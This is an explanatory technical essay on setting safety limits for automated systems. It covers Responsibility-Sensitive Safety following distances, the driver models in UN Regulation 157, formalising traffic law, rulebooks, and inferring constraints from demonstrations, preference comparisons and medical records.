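Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (67 mph), the response takes 1 second, a is 2 m/s² and B is 8 m/s². During the response the following car covers 30 metres, plus 1 metre from accelerating, and reaches 32 m/s. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 128 metres to stop. The car in front stops in 56.25 metres, so the gap must be at least 30 + 1 + 128 − 56.25 = 102.75 metres. If the following car brakes at 6 m/s² instead, its braking distance drops to 85.3 metres and the minimum gap to about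 60 metres.

RSS also specifies what a car must do when the gap becomes too small. The car may keep accelerating at up to a during the response time, and must then brake at b or harder until it has stopped or the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that a car obeying this rule never hits the one in front, as long as the one in front never brakes harder than B or rolls backwards. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed the result for cars in a single lane using a theorem prover, software that checks every step of a proof.

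### Choosing the values

The proof holds for any values that meet its conditions, and therefore gives no help in choosing them. The distance is sensitive to all of them, as a few changes to the example show:

| Following car brakes at | Car in front brakes at | Response time | Minimum gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 1 s | 103 m |
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 1 s | 60 m |
| 6 m/s² | 9.8 m/s² | 1 s | 70 m |
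| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 0.5 s | 39 m |
| 6 m/s² | no limit | 1 s | 116 m |

The last row is equivalent to treating the car in front as stationary. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rejected such caution because it would prevent normal traffic flow. They acknowledged that a higher B makes the model's assumptions hold more often and its driving more defensive. They wanted regulators to set reasonable values.

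Sources disagree even about what b means. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logic, treats b as the hardest braking that is still comfortable. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, treat it as the least braking the following car can be relied on to achieve. Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2022), in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, treat it as an estimate of that car's maximum braking. A car with good brakes on a dry road might have a comfortable limit of 3 or 4 m/s² and a physical limit twice as high. If an engineer uses the comfortable limit, the safety distance depends partly on passengers' preferences.

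The braking value for the car in front is a guess, because the vehicle is unfamiliar. Koopman and colleagues note that most cars are not designed to brake harder than 1 g (9.8 m/s²), but some on public roads probably can. Better tyres, upgraded brakes and even the strength of the driver's leg make a difference. If the follower in the example leaves 60 metres, assuming the car in front brakes at 8 m/s², and it brakes at 9.8 m/s² instead, the gap is about 10 metres too short.

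Koopman and colleagues also found a case that the formula does not cover, and added a term for it. The formula compares where the two cars come to rest, which is enough only if the following car brakes less hard than the one in front. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s when the one in front, which is poorly maintained, starts braking at 5 m/s². The follower continues at 30 m/s for one second and then brakes at 8 m/s². The follower would stop in a shorter distance, so the formula gives a minimum gap of zero. But because the car in front starts slowing a second earlier, the follower hits it before either has stopped unless the gap is more than about 6.7 metres.

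IEEE, the engineers' professional body, has tried to get developers to make their assumptions explicit through its standard 2846, published in April 2022. For common driving scenarios, the standard lists the assumptions a safety model must make about what other road users can reasonably be expected to do. These assumptions concern how pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles move, according to IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022). A developer modelling car-following must assume some limit on how hard the car in front will brake, but the standard does not set that limit. IEEE's *WG*, the web page of the group that wrote the standard, lists a later guide, 3321-2024, on ways to identify and validate values or ranges for different performance targets. The standard does not cover errors in perceiving or predicting other road users, and it does not guarantee that a system is safe. An amendment, 2846a-2025,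 has the same scope.

### The driver models in UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), the UN rule on automated lane keeping, sets numerical values for systems that drive a car on motorways and similar roads. The original 2021 version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and the version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h. The system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable".

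The 2021 text reproduced by Lexploria, a legal database, requires a car following another at 60 km/h to keep a gap of at least 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres. At that speed, the RSS formula gives 44 or 29 metres with the two braking values used above, and 20 metres with the values Mattas and colleagues used in their simulations.

Cut-ins, in which a slower car moves into the lane just ahead, are harder because the other driver creates the danger. The regulation has a formula for deciding whether the automated car should have avoided the crash. It must do so if the time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed, exceeds

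closing speed / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s,

provided that the other car's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds. The first term allows for braking at 6 m/s² and the second for reacting and building up the braking force. If the automated car is doing 60 km/h and the other 10, the threshold is about 1.5 seconds, or 21 metres. The system must avoid a collision if the other car cuts in 22 metres ahead, but at 20 metres the formula treats the collision as unavoidable.

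An annex adds two simulated drivers for guidance. In a cut-in, the "competent and careful" driver does not react until the other car has moved more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and 0.75 seconds to start braking, and reaches full braking of about 7.6 m/s² after another 0.6 seconds. The driver brakes only if the time to collision is below 2 seconds.

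The annex's other driver model is the Fuzzy Safety Model, which Mattas and colleagues developed at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It rates the danger on a scale from 0 to 1 and brakes in proportion, gently at first and at up to 6 m/s² when a crash is imminent, instead of switching from no braking to full braking.

Mattas and colleagues compared the two driver models, the regulation's formula and a version of RSS on drone recordings of German motorways. They tested the models on the 99 most severe cut-ins. None had ended in a crash, so a good model should class all of them as preventable. A model that braked too readily would also pass that test, so they ran the models on 243,897 pairs of vehicles that stayed in neighbouring lanes and did not need to react to each other.

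| Model | Cut-ins classed as unpreventable, of 99 | Needless braking, of 243,897 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation's formula | 14 | 0 |
| Competent and careful driver | 9 | 3 |
| RSS | 0 | 786 |
| Fuzzy Safety Model | 0 | 15,782 |

In the cases that the formula or the competent and careful driver model classed as unpreventable, the real drivers never braked harder than 3 m/s², because they saw the cut-in coming and eased off early. A manufacturer judged by either model could therefore be excused for a crash that ordinary drivers easily avoid. RSS and the Fuzzy Safety Model differed in how often they braked needlessly and in how hard, with RSS braking hard and the Fuzzy Safety Model mostly gently. In some simulated cut-ins at close range, RSS caused a collision by braking when the car would have cleared the other car at constant speed.

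The researchers were comparing their own model with its rivals, and did not tune any model's values to the data. They expected that different values would change how hard RSS braked, but that it would still react either fully or not at all. A later test campaign by Vass, Mattas and colleagues, who belong to the same research group, also favoured the Fuzzy Safety Model, as a way of sorting cut-in tests by difficulty.

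In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) tested driver models that they had not developed themselves. They took 38 near-crashes caused by cut-ins from a large American study of everyday driving and replaced the real driver's braking with each model's response. With no response, 24 would have ended in a crash. The competent and careful driver model reacted in 34 cases, braked later than the human in 27 of them, typically by half a second, and crashed in three. The Fuzzy Safety Model avoided every crash but braked earlier than the human in 28 of the 38 cases, once for a car two lanes away.

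The real drivers in this sample were mostly under 35 and, the authors believe, no more careful than average, which makes the supposedly careful model's late braking more worrying. An overcautious model, by contrast, may slow down before a sudden cut-in that no careful human would anticipate. Under the regulation, an automated car would then be at fault for failing to prevent a collision that people cannot prevent either.

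The two research groups even describe the perception stage of the competent and careful driver model differently. Olleja and colleagues give it as 0.4 seconds, while Mattas and colleagues give it as a further 0.72 metres of sideways movement by the other car. The two descriptions agree if that car moves sideways at 1.8 m/s. At 0.5 m/s, it takes over 1.4 seconds to move 0.72 metres, so the simulated driver reacts about a second later under the distance-based description.

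### Traffic law in formal logic

Other researchers start from the law. They usually write its rules in a temporal logic, a language for statements about what must hold always, eventually or until something else happens. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) gives the example that if the light is red, the car must eventually stop before the intersection. Metric temporal logic adds time limits, and signal temporal logic works with measured quantities such as speed and distance. Some of these languages also allow a computer to calculate by how much a car kept or broke a rule. If the required gap is 30 metres and the smallest gap on a journey was 27, the score is −3 metres.

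The red-light rule is easy to write as a formula because the law is already close to a yes-or-no condition. The German rule on following distance is harder. Drivers must "generally" stay far enough back to stop safely even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. In *SanDRA* (2025), a large language model proposes manoeuvres and a separate program checks them against rules that include this one. Writing it as a formula required assuming a maximum braking rate for each car, with the car in front able to brake harder. RSS needs the same two numbers, which the German rule does not specify.

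The word "generally" has no counterpart in the logic either. Whoever formalises the rule can drop the word, which makes the rule stricter than the law, or replace it with a list of exceptions, which leaves out any that nobody thought of. The same German provision forbids the driver in front from braking hard without a compelling reason. A formula needs a figure for "hard" and a list of compelling reasons, but a court may later accept a reason that is not on the list. Formalising "reasonable" also means replacing it with a number or a list.

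Translating traffic rules into formal terms is becoming easier to automate. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) deals with converting them into PROLOG, a logic-based programming language, and cites several projects that use language models to formalise them. A language model could also propose a figure for "hard" braking, but someone would still have to justify it.

### Ranking rules that conflict

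A car sometimes cannot obey every rule at once. Suppose it comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow road with a solid centre line. It can pass within its lane, leaving 1.2 metres instead of the recommended 1.5. It can also cross the line and leave 1.6 metres, or stay behind and hold up traffic. If one of the rules requires the car to make progress, a planner that treats them all as absolute has no solution.

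Censi and colleagues proposed a way to handle conflicts between driving rules in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). In a rulebook, each rule scores how badly a possible trajectory violates it, and the rules have an order of priority. A trajectory that does worse on one rule can still be preferable if it does better on a more important one. The order may be partial, so the people writing a rulebook can leave two rules unranked if they see no reason to put either first.

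If clearance ranks above the centre line and the line above progress, the car stays behind the cyclist, but if progress ranks above the line, the car crosses it, assuming the other lane is clear. The ranking settles the dispute between the cyclist and the drivers behind her, and writing it down at least lets both sides see the ranking.

With a strict ranking, designers don't have to decide how many minutes of delay are worth ten centimetres of clearance. But if clearance ranks above delay, being one centimetre short counts for more than any delay, however long. Designers can soften this by ignoring small violations or by combining several rules into a weighted score, but then they need numbers again. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) combines strict ranking with formal logic to plan a route that violates the highest-ranked rules as little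 as possible before considering the lower ones.

### Does precision expose the judgement or hide it?

Supporters of formal models accept that the models' assumed values are choices. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) points out that a car guarding against every possible vehicle ahead would have to follow each one as if it had a racing car's brakes. The assumed values therefore set a "culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness". On this view, a formula is useful because it lets everyone see where the balance lies and argue for a different one. IEEE likewise credits formal models with making a vehicle's decisions more transparent.

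Because Regulation 157 contains numbers, researchers could run its model of a careful driver through real near-crashes and show that the model brakes too late. They could not have done this with the phrase "competent and careful" alone. Industry could also object. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 157* lists papers that carmakers' and suppliers' associations submitted in July 2021, one on their concerns about a proposed performance model and another on what braking is feasible.

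The regulation publishes values for its competent and careful driver, but Olleja and colleagues found that it gives neither sources nor reasons for them, although the Japanese carmakers' association has published some background. Setting values such as 0.75 seconds and 7.6 m/s² meant deciding which people to measure and how good a driver had to be, as well as measuring, but a reader may take them simply for measurements of careful people. A proof that a car will never hit the one in front holds only while the car in front brakes no harder than its assumed limit, so it can similarly mislead readers who take it as a statement about real roads.

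Koopman and colleagues make this objection, although one of them, Weast, worked at Intel, which then owned Mobileye. They say that choosing a "worst" case that is only probably the worst "simply buries the problem". They also point out that one cautious value for all conditions would not work, because a gap suited to an icy hill would make a car unusable on a dry, flat road. They propose dividing the car's operating conditions into many small regions, each with its own strict limits on friction, slope and braking, and proving the car safe within each. The uncertainty is then whether the car has correctly identified its region. Engineers can estimate how often it will be wrong, but somebody has to decide what error rate is acceptable.

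## Inferring a safety limit from behaviour and comparisons

Engineers who cannot justify a figure for a careful driver's following distance could try to infer one from careful drivers. They would record how these people drive, or ask people which of two recorded journeys was safer, then use a program to find the limit that best explains the data. Researchers call this constraint inference. It is most appealing when people know how to stay safe but cannot write the rule down. Researchers have partly worked out in theory how much a program can learn this way, and have tested the rest in experiments, mostly on simulated people.

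### What a detour shows

In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) start from the idea that people take detours for a reason. Their program is given demonstrations (recordings of someone doing a task safely), a model of how the machine moves, and the quantity the demonstrator was trying to minimise, such as distance. It then generates other paths that would have done the same task with a lower value of that quantity. If the demonstrator chose the safe path with the lowest value, every path with a lower one must break a rule that the program was not given.

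To find the rule, the program divides the space into cells and marks each as safe or unsafe. Every cell on a demonstrated path must be safe, and every more efficient path must contain at least one unsafe cell. Suppose a robot could cross a yard through cells A and B, but the demonstrator steers it around them by a longer route. At least one of the two cells must be unsafe, but this demonstration doesn't show which. If the demonstrator takes the robot through A on another trip, then A is safe and B must be unsafe.

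If a cell in a far corner of the yard is not on any short cut, the demonstrator would behave the same way whether it was safe or unsafe. We can learn about a region from safe behaviour only if crossing it would have improved the route. Chou and colleagues can guarantee that some cells are unsafe, but may miss others that no demonstration exposed. A controller that treated all the remaining cells as safe could drive into the ones they missed.

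People seldom find the lowest-cost path, so the method allows the demonstrator's cost to exceed the lowest by up to a stated fraction. If a demonstrated path has a cost of 110 and the demonstrator is within 10 per cent of the best, the best safe path has a cost of at least 100, so only paths below 100 must be unsafe. A short cut with a cost of 105 might be safe, as the demonstrator may have missed it.

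The assumption that the program knows what the demonstrator wants is harder to meet. Chou and colleagues make this assumption because without it, nobody could tell whether a demonstrator avoided a path because it was forbidden or because she preferred another.

Consider a driver who always keeps a two-second gap. She may have a rule never to go below two seconds. She may have a looser rule, say 1.2 seconds, and stay further back because being close makes her uneasy. Or she may have no rule at all. To see how all three could leave the same record, suppose she chooses the gap g, in seconds, that minimises

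wg + k/g,

where w is how much delay matters to her and k is how much closeness bothers her. With no rule, her best gap is √(k/w). On an ordinary day w is 1, and on a day when she is late for a flight it is 4.

| Driver | k | Her own limit | Gap on an ordinary day | Gap when late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm rule | 1 | 2 s | 2 s | 2 s |
| Looser rule and a taste for comfort | 4 | 1.2 s | 2 s | 1.2 s |
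| No rule | 4 | none | 2 s | 1 s |

An analyst could not tell these drivers apart by watching them for ten years of ordinary days. Watching them on one day when they are late would be enough, but only if the analyst knew how much more the delay mattered that day and that nothing else about the driver had changed. A driver who drops her two-second rule to 1.2 seconds whenever she is late would look exactly like the driver in the second row.

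### When a limit looks like a preference

The driver's three explanations illustrate the general problem of identifiability, which is whether even unlimited data would single out one answer. In *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) studied the reverse of constraint inference, assuming that the observer knows the constraint and has to infer the reward, meaning what the person wants.

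In one of their examples, a person chooses between two actions. The second is worth 2 more than the first, but a limit allows her to choose it at most 75 per cent of the time. As in most models of this kind, her choices are slightly random, with better actions more likely. She would choose the second action about 88 per cent of the time without the limit, and chooses it 75 per cent of the time with it. A person with no limit who valued the second action at only 1.1 more than the first would also choose it 75 per cent of the time.

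Someone already at a limit would stay there even if she wanted the restricted thing more strongly, so an observer who knows about the limit can conclude only that she values the second action at least 1.1 more. If the observer doesn't know about the limit, her choices won't show whether one exists.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove the general version. When no limit restricts such a person, an observer can recover her reward except for changes that never affect the best behaviour, such as a bonus she gains on reaching a state and loses on leaving it. When a limit does restrict her, the observer can't recover her reward even that closely, because if a reward r explains her behaviour, so does r + λc, where c is the limit's cost function and λ is any non-negative number.

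An engineer may want to reuse a reward that a program has learned. There is a proof that the learned reward is sure to produce the right behaviour under slightly different physics and any other limit only if it matches the true reward up to a constant. Drivers who all keep to a legal minimum gap therefore leave no evidence of how they would drive if the minimum changed. An analyst can get round this by assuming that the reward depends on a few known features. This assumption does not come from the data, but the proof includes a check on whether it is narrow enough.

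### Learning from several tasks

The late-for-a-flight example suggests a remedy: watching people do different tasks under the same rule. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a kitchen, where a helper should not break plates whether making toast or washing up.

In each round, their program first finds the most rewarding behaviour that its current guess at the constraint allows. It then revises the guess to penalise that behaviour as heavily as possible compared with the demonstrator's. Over many rounds, the guess comes to forbid rewarding behaviour that the demonstrator could have chosen but didn't.

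Inferring a limit from demonstrations of only one task tends to forbid far too much. Suppose a woman can drive to work by two equally good roads and takes the northern one ten days running. The chance of this would be 1 in 1,024 if she chose at random each day, but it would be certain if the southern road were forbidden. A program that looks for the explanation that makes her choices most likely will conclude that the southern road is forbidden, although she may only be following a habit. Kim and colleagues note that a program which considers every possible behaviour tends to forbid every state the demonstrator did not visit.

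They tested the remedy in a simulated maze with ten tasks, each with its own start and goal. A four-legged robot could walk through the walls, but each step it spent inside one counted as a violation. When the program learned from demonstrations of a single task, it inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning a separate constraint from each task and then combining the ten did not work either. The program recovered approximately the right maze when it learned one constraint from all ten tasks together.

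In Kim and colleagues' theory, recovering the safety limit exactly requires as many different demonstrators' policies as there are combinations of state and action, and each policy has to be the best possible and reach the limit. A toy system with 100 states and 5 actions would need 500. They consider this unrealistic and offer a weaker guarantee. If future tasks come from the same source as the demonstrated ones, enough demonstrated tasks will yield a constraint under which the machine is, on average, about as safe as the demonstrators. Halving the error in that guarantee takes about four times as many tasks. Because the guarantee is an average over tasks, it permits bad behaviour on a rare one.

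The demonstrators in these experiments were simulated agents that the researchers had trained with the true constraint, so the program's answer could be compared with it. In another test the agents obeyed a speed limit of 0.75, and the program found it almost exactly, but the researchers had told it to consider only linear functions of speed. For a requirement such as leaving cyclists enough room, much of the difficulty is deciding whether the relevant quantity is distance, speed or the vehicle's size. When the researchers added random errors to the agents' actions, the program no longer recovered the limit exactly, although the behaviour it learned was just as safe.

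Kim and colleagues describe a more cautious way to use demonstrations, which they attribute to David Lindner and others. The program lets the machine do only mixtures of demonstrated behaviours and treats everything else as unsafe. This method doesn't require knowing what the demonstrators wanted, but the machine may do very badly on any new task.

### States from which failure is unavoidable

Even with good data, the inferred limit may not be the one the demonstrator had in mind. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second towards a wall across the road. If it can brake at 6 m/s², it needs 75 metres to stop. A safe driver would never be 60 metres from the wall at that speed, because she would be certain to hit it. Her recorded driving would be the same whether her rule was "do not touch the wall" or "do not be within 75 metres of the wall at 30 metres per second".

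Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that constraint inference recovers the second kind of rule, which is to stay out of the backward reachable tube. The tube contains the failure set (the states in which something has already gone wrong) and every other state from which failure has become unavoidable. Safe demonstrations never enter the tube, and avoiding the failure set produces exactly the same behaviour as avoiding the tube. The proof assumes a perfect learning program and a demonstrator who visits every safe state at least occasionally.

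Qadri and colleagues simulated a small car steering round a circular obstacle to see how far this holds when learning is imperfect. One version of the car could turn and change speed quickly, and the other was sluggish. For each version, they trained simulated drivers that knew where the obstacle was, and gave the learning program about 200 demonstrations with different starts and goals. They also computed each car's true tube by a standard numerical method. The inferred regions resembled the true tubes, which were barely larger than the obstacle for the agile car and clearly larger for the sluggish one. They suggest that other researchers missed the difference because those researchers usually tested agile machines.

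For a controller in the same vehicle, the tube is arguably more useful. But the tube depends on the brakes as well as the wall, which causes problems when engineers apply the limit to another vehicle. A lorry that brakes at 3 m/s² needs 150 metres to stop from 30 metres per second, and a car that brakes at 9 m/s² needs 50. If the car uses a limit inferred from lorry drivers, it will slow down long before it has to. The following distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety also varies with the assumed brakes, but engineers can see the braking values in its formula and change them, which they can't do with an inferred region.

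Transferring a limit the other way, from an extremely agile machine to a sluggish one, does no harm in theory, because the inferred region is then just the obstacle and the sluggish machine's planner can calculate when to brake. This works only if the planner looks ahead. A lorry that checked only its present state against the car's limit would be allowed at 60 metres, where it could no longer stop in time.

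Qadri and colleagues propose collecting demonstrations from machines with different abilities and keeping only the region that all the inferred limits share, which should approximate the failure set. They have not yet tested this.

An insulin controller would raise the same difficulty. Nobody can take insulin back out of the body, so a careful patient with a lot of it still active will eat something when her glucose is 90 mg/dL and falling, well before it reaches 70. A program that learned from her behaviour would tend to set the limit at "90 and falling with that much insulin active". That might be a good rule for her, but it would not show the level at which low glucose begins to harm her.

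### From comparisons to costs

Demonstrations need a skilled person with the right equipment and, for some hazards, nerve. It is easier to show people two recorded runs of a machine and ask which was safer. To turn the answers into a cost function, researchers usually use a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. If two runs have costs C₁ and C₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is

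P(1 preferred to 2) = e^C₂ / (e^C₁ + e^C₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(C₁ − C₂)).

If two runs have equal costs, the probability of choosing the first is 50 per cent. This rises to 73 per cent if the first run's cost is lower by 1, and to 88 per cent if it is lower by 2. A program adjusts the costs until these probabilities match the answers as closely as possible.

The formula uses only the difference between two runs' costs. Adding 100 to every run's cost would change no probability, so comparisons cannot show where safe ends and unsafe begins. A ranking does not fix the scale either, since doubling every cost keeps the order. If people are inconsistent, how often they choose the costlier run does set a scale in the model, but its unit reflects how reliably people tell two runs apart, not how much harm the runs do.

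The scale is least reliable for the worst runs, because nearly everyone would prefer a scraped bumper to either a broken leg or three deaths. In the model, people prefer the better run 99.995 per cent of the time when the cost difference is 10 and 99.9999998 per cent of the time when it is 20, and no realistic number of comparisons could distinguish those rates.

Safe reinforcement learning, however, usually limits the average cost, which depends on these large values. Suppose three runs have true costs of 0, 1 and 20. Their average is 7, which exceeds a limit of 3. A program that learned only the order of the runs might assign them costs of 0, 1 and 2. The order is correct, but the average is now 1, so the controller appears to meet the limit.

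Researchers can improve on this by also asking people whether each run was safe. If they call the third run unsafe, its inferred cost must be above the limit of 3. The label doesn't show how far above, so the inferred cost could be 4. The average would then be 1.67, and the controller would still pass.

### The dead zone and its tests

Li and colleagues designed their method to address this weakness. They argue that the costs of unsafe behaviour usually have a heavy tail, meaning that a few runs have far higher costs than the rest, because one failure leads to others. For instance, a robot that has just hit an obstacle is more likely to be somewhere dangerous. They found that the Bradley-Terry model instead tends to produce a roughly symmetrical spread of costs, which underestimates the average cost, so dangerous controllers pass as safe.

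The remedy is a "dead zone". The method shifts the learned costs so that the limit is at zero. Ordinary training pushes up the cost of every unsafe run to get it above zero, but the push weakens quickly once the cost is there. With a dead zone of width δ, training pushes to get the cost above δ instead. The strength of the push on an unsafe run with cost C changes from 1/(1 + e^C) to 1/(1 + e^(C−δ)). At a cost of 4, a dead zone of width 1 raises it from 0.018 to 0.047, which is about 2.6 times as strong.

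The second push is provably stronger at every cost, so each unsafe run gets a higher cost from the same starting point and the tail becomes heavier. The proof does not show that the tail becomes as heavy as the true one. In the example with three runs, the average exceeds 3 only if the inferred cost of the third run rises above 8, and the theory gives no way to choose a width that would achieve this.

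The method also includes a term that rewards the program for spreading out its costs, because a controller learns little from nearly equal costs. In a second stage of labelling, the program collects labels for runs by the controller it is currently training, and adjusts the dead zone until the share of runs it classes as unsafe matches the share labelled unsafe. This is sensible, but a matching share does not show whether the unsafe runs cost 4 or 20.

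Li and colleagues ran their main tests on six simulated robot tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a public set of benchmarks. In three of them, a robot must move forward as fast as it can without breaking a speed limit. In the other three, it must reach a goal, push a box or press the right button without hitting anything. Each step above the speed limit and each collision adds 1 to the cost. Li and colleagues compared their method with RLSF, an earlier method that learns a yes-or-no cost from feedback, and with a plain Bradley-Terry model. A fourth controller, which received the true costs, served as a reference. The table gives the average true cost of each controller after training.

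| Task | Limit | True costs given | Dead zone | RLSF | Plain Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 5 | 4.82 | 4.66 | 3.26 | 5.58 |
| Walker | 5 | 4.88 | 4.62 | 3.66 | 4.91 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5.03 | 4.85 | 4.05 | 5.89 |
| Reach a goal | 20 | 20.70 | 18.50 | 8.20 | 26.97 |
| Push a box | 35 | 36.17 | 34.86 | 20.05 | 41.85 |
| Press a button | 40 | 38.25 | 37.51 | 4.26 | 50.78 |

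Averaged over five training runs, the plain model broke the limit in five of the six tasks, and the dead-zone method stayed within it in all six. The button task had a spread of 5.65 around its average of 37.51, so some of its runs may well have gone over 40.

RLSF's controllers were safe because they did very little useful work. In the goal task, RLSF scored 5.78 for useful work, against 23.41 for the dead-zone method and 23.50 for the controller that knew the true costs. It had inferred an average cost of about 90 for behaviour whose true cost was about 8. Li and colleagues attribute this to giving RLSF feedback on whole runs, since it works better with feedback on short segments. Their own method also sacrificed useful work for safety in the box-pushing task, doing about a third less than the reference controller.

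A learned cost that predicts people's choices more accurately can still produce a worse controller, so predictive accuracy may be an unreliable way to check it. In the button task, the plain model was right about 82 per cent of the time and the dead-zone model about 80 per cent, but the plain model's controller went more than a quarter over the limit while the dead-zone model's controller kept to it.

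The width of the dead zone strongly affected the true cost. In the goal task, where the limit was 20, the true cost was 28.05 with no dead zone, 27.46 with a width of 0.1, 18.50 with a width of 1 and 16.49 with a width of 2. The researchers preferred a width of 1 because it brought the learned costs closest to the true ones and gave the best balance of safety and reward. An engineer who had only people's answers could not make that comparison, because it requires the true costs. Without the second stage of labelling, the true cost in the same task was 22.70, which is above the limit.

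They repeated the comparison in two simulated motorway tasks, in which a car incurs a cost for leaving the road, speeding or getting too close to other vehicles. Their controllers had costs of 0.07 and 0.08, below the limit of 0.1, while the plain model's controllers exceeded it. The heavy-tail argument does not obviously explain this difference, because in the blocked-road task the two methods' learned costs were almost equally far from the true costs (5.9 and 6.0 on the researchers' distance measure). Something else in the method may explain it.

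### What a known cost can and cannot test

A program with access to the true cost, rather than a person, compared all the robot and motorway runs. It answered up to 20,000 questions per task. It always chose the run with the lower cost, and labelled a run unsafe if its cost exceeded the limit. Most of the runs it compared came from a controller trained on the true cost.

This is common practice, for good reasons. Asking people 20,000 questions for each task would be expensive. Researchers also need a known cost to find out when a controller that looks safe by the learned measure is unsafe by the true one, as happened with the plain model. If people had supplied the labels, that failure might have gone unnoticed.

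Such a test shows that a method can recover a limit when one exists, has the form the method assumes, and determines the answers. It cannot show that people's idea of safety has this form, or that obeying the recovered limit would keep the real risk acceptable. In the robot tasks, Li and colleagues followed standard practice and set higher limits for harder tasks, so those limits are not judgements about acceptable risk. When they tried a limit of 20 for every task, all the methods did so little useful work in the box and button tasks that comparing them was uninformative.

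The researchers acknowledge that their method assumes answers free of error and inconsistency, and they tested it without that assumption by corrupting some of the labels. In the goal task, the distance between learned and true costs rose from 16.8 with clean labels to 36.8 with 10 per cent noise, not much better than the plain model's 42.7 with clean labels. At 30 per cent it reached 82.8, slightly worse than the plain model. Real disagreement is harder to handle than this kind of noise, because one group of people may consistently want a stricter limit than another.

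In one experiment, on a language model, people did supply the labels. The researchers trained a small model on a public collection of human judgements about which of two answers was more harmful. A larger model judged the answers for harmlessness and preferred the small model's 82.1 per cent of the time, compared with 76.5 per cent for an established method. This suggests the approach can work with human labels. But the experiment does not show that the learned limit was correct, because there was no true cost to compare with and another model judged the answers.

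People can also correct a machine while it moves, by nudging a robot's arm or turning a steering wheel. A correction shows that the person prefers a different movement, and in which direction. Suppose engineers know that the smallest gap a passenger considers safe between her car and a parked one is somewhere between 0 and 1.6 metres. If they can tell from each correction, or the lack of one, which half of the remaining range contains her limit, four trials will narrow the range to 10 centimetres. This assumes that she corrects the car only when it is past her limit. If she reaches for the wheel early because she needs time to react, the program will infer a wider limit than the one she holds. If she reaches for it because she dislikes being close, the program will learn what gap she finds comfortable rather than what gap she considers safe.

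### Learning from doctors' records

Hospital records contain demonstrations by experts treating real patients. *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (Fang, Liu and Gong, 2024) used them to infer limits on treatment for sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors often give these patients vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. A typical dose is 0.1 to 0.2 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute. Doses above 0.5 are considered high, and other studies have linked doses above 0.75 to more deaths.

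An earlier learning program with no safety constraint recommended a dose above 0.75 in 7.44 per cent of cases, while doctors gave that much in 2.27 per cent. It also recommended abrupt dose changes, of more than 0.75 between consecutive time points, in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 2.45 per cent for doctors. Fang and colleagues object to capping the dose for everyone because patients differ in what they can tolerate.

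They also found that doctors give different doses to patients with the same current readings, because doctors consider what has happened so far. The cost function in their model depends on the whole history of treatment, rather than only on the present state and action as in the standard model, and gives extra weight to the moments that matter most.

Because a program cannot try out dangerous doses on patients, Fang and colleagues trained a second model on the records to imitate how patients respond, and used it to generate courses of treatment that might break the doctors' unstated limits. The program then learned a cost function that separates these generated treatments from the real ones. When they trained a treatment policy under that cost function, the policy stopped recommending very high doses and sudden changes altogether.

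No true cost exists for this problem, so the researchers scored the policy another way. They took equal numbers of patients who had lived and died and calculated how far the policy's dose for each patient was from the doctor's. They then counted the survivors in the half with the smallest differences. Chance alone would give about 50 per cent. A higher share suggests that the policy agrees more with the treatment of patients who lived. The paper reports an improvement of 8.85 per cent over the unconstrained program.

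Such a score can mislead because doctors give higher doses to sicker patients. A policy that recommended a low dose for everyone would most closely match the treatment of patients who had needed little of the drug, and who were more likely to survive anyway. It could score well and still deny the drug to patients who would die without it. The link between doses above 0.75 and death can mislead for the same reason.

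The fall to zero is also ambiguous. The doctors whose records served as examples of safe treatment exceeded 0.75 in about one case in 44. If those doses were right for exceptionally ill patients, a policy that never gives them has learned a stricter limit than the experts used. If they were mistakes, the method is wrong to assume that all the demonstrations were safe. The records show what the doctors gave and who survived, but not what would have happened to the same patients on a lower dose.

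## How far experts agree on hazards, ratings and labels

A program can infer a limit from people's behaviour only if those people already behave safely. For a new kind of plant or vehicle, there may be nobody to learn from, so companies ask experts to work out in advance what could go wrong, how likely it is and how much harm it would do. Engineers use the answers to decide which safety requirements to write and how much effort to spend on each.

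Nobody can check most of these judgements when they are made, because the accidents in question have usually never happened. But researchers can give the same system to several experts and compare their answers. If the answers differ widely, most of them must be wrong, but experts who agree may all be right or may all have made the same mistake.

*Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment* (Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues, 2017) adopts three tests of agreement: the same analysts repeat their own analysis, different teams use the same method and data, or different teams choose their own methods and data. The third test is the hardest to pass and the closest to industry practice.

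### How analysts search for hazards

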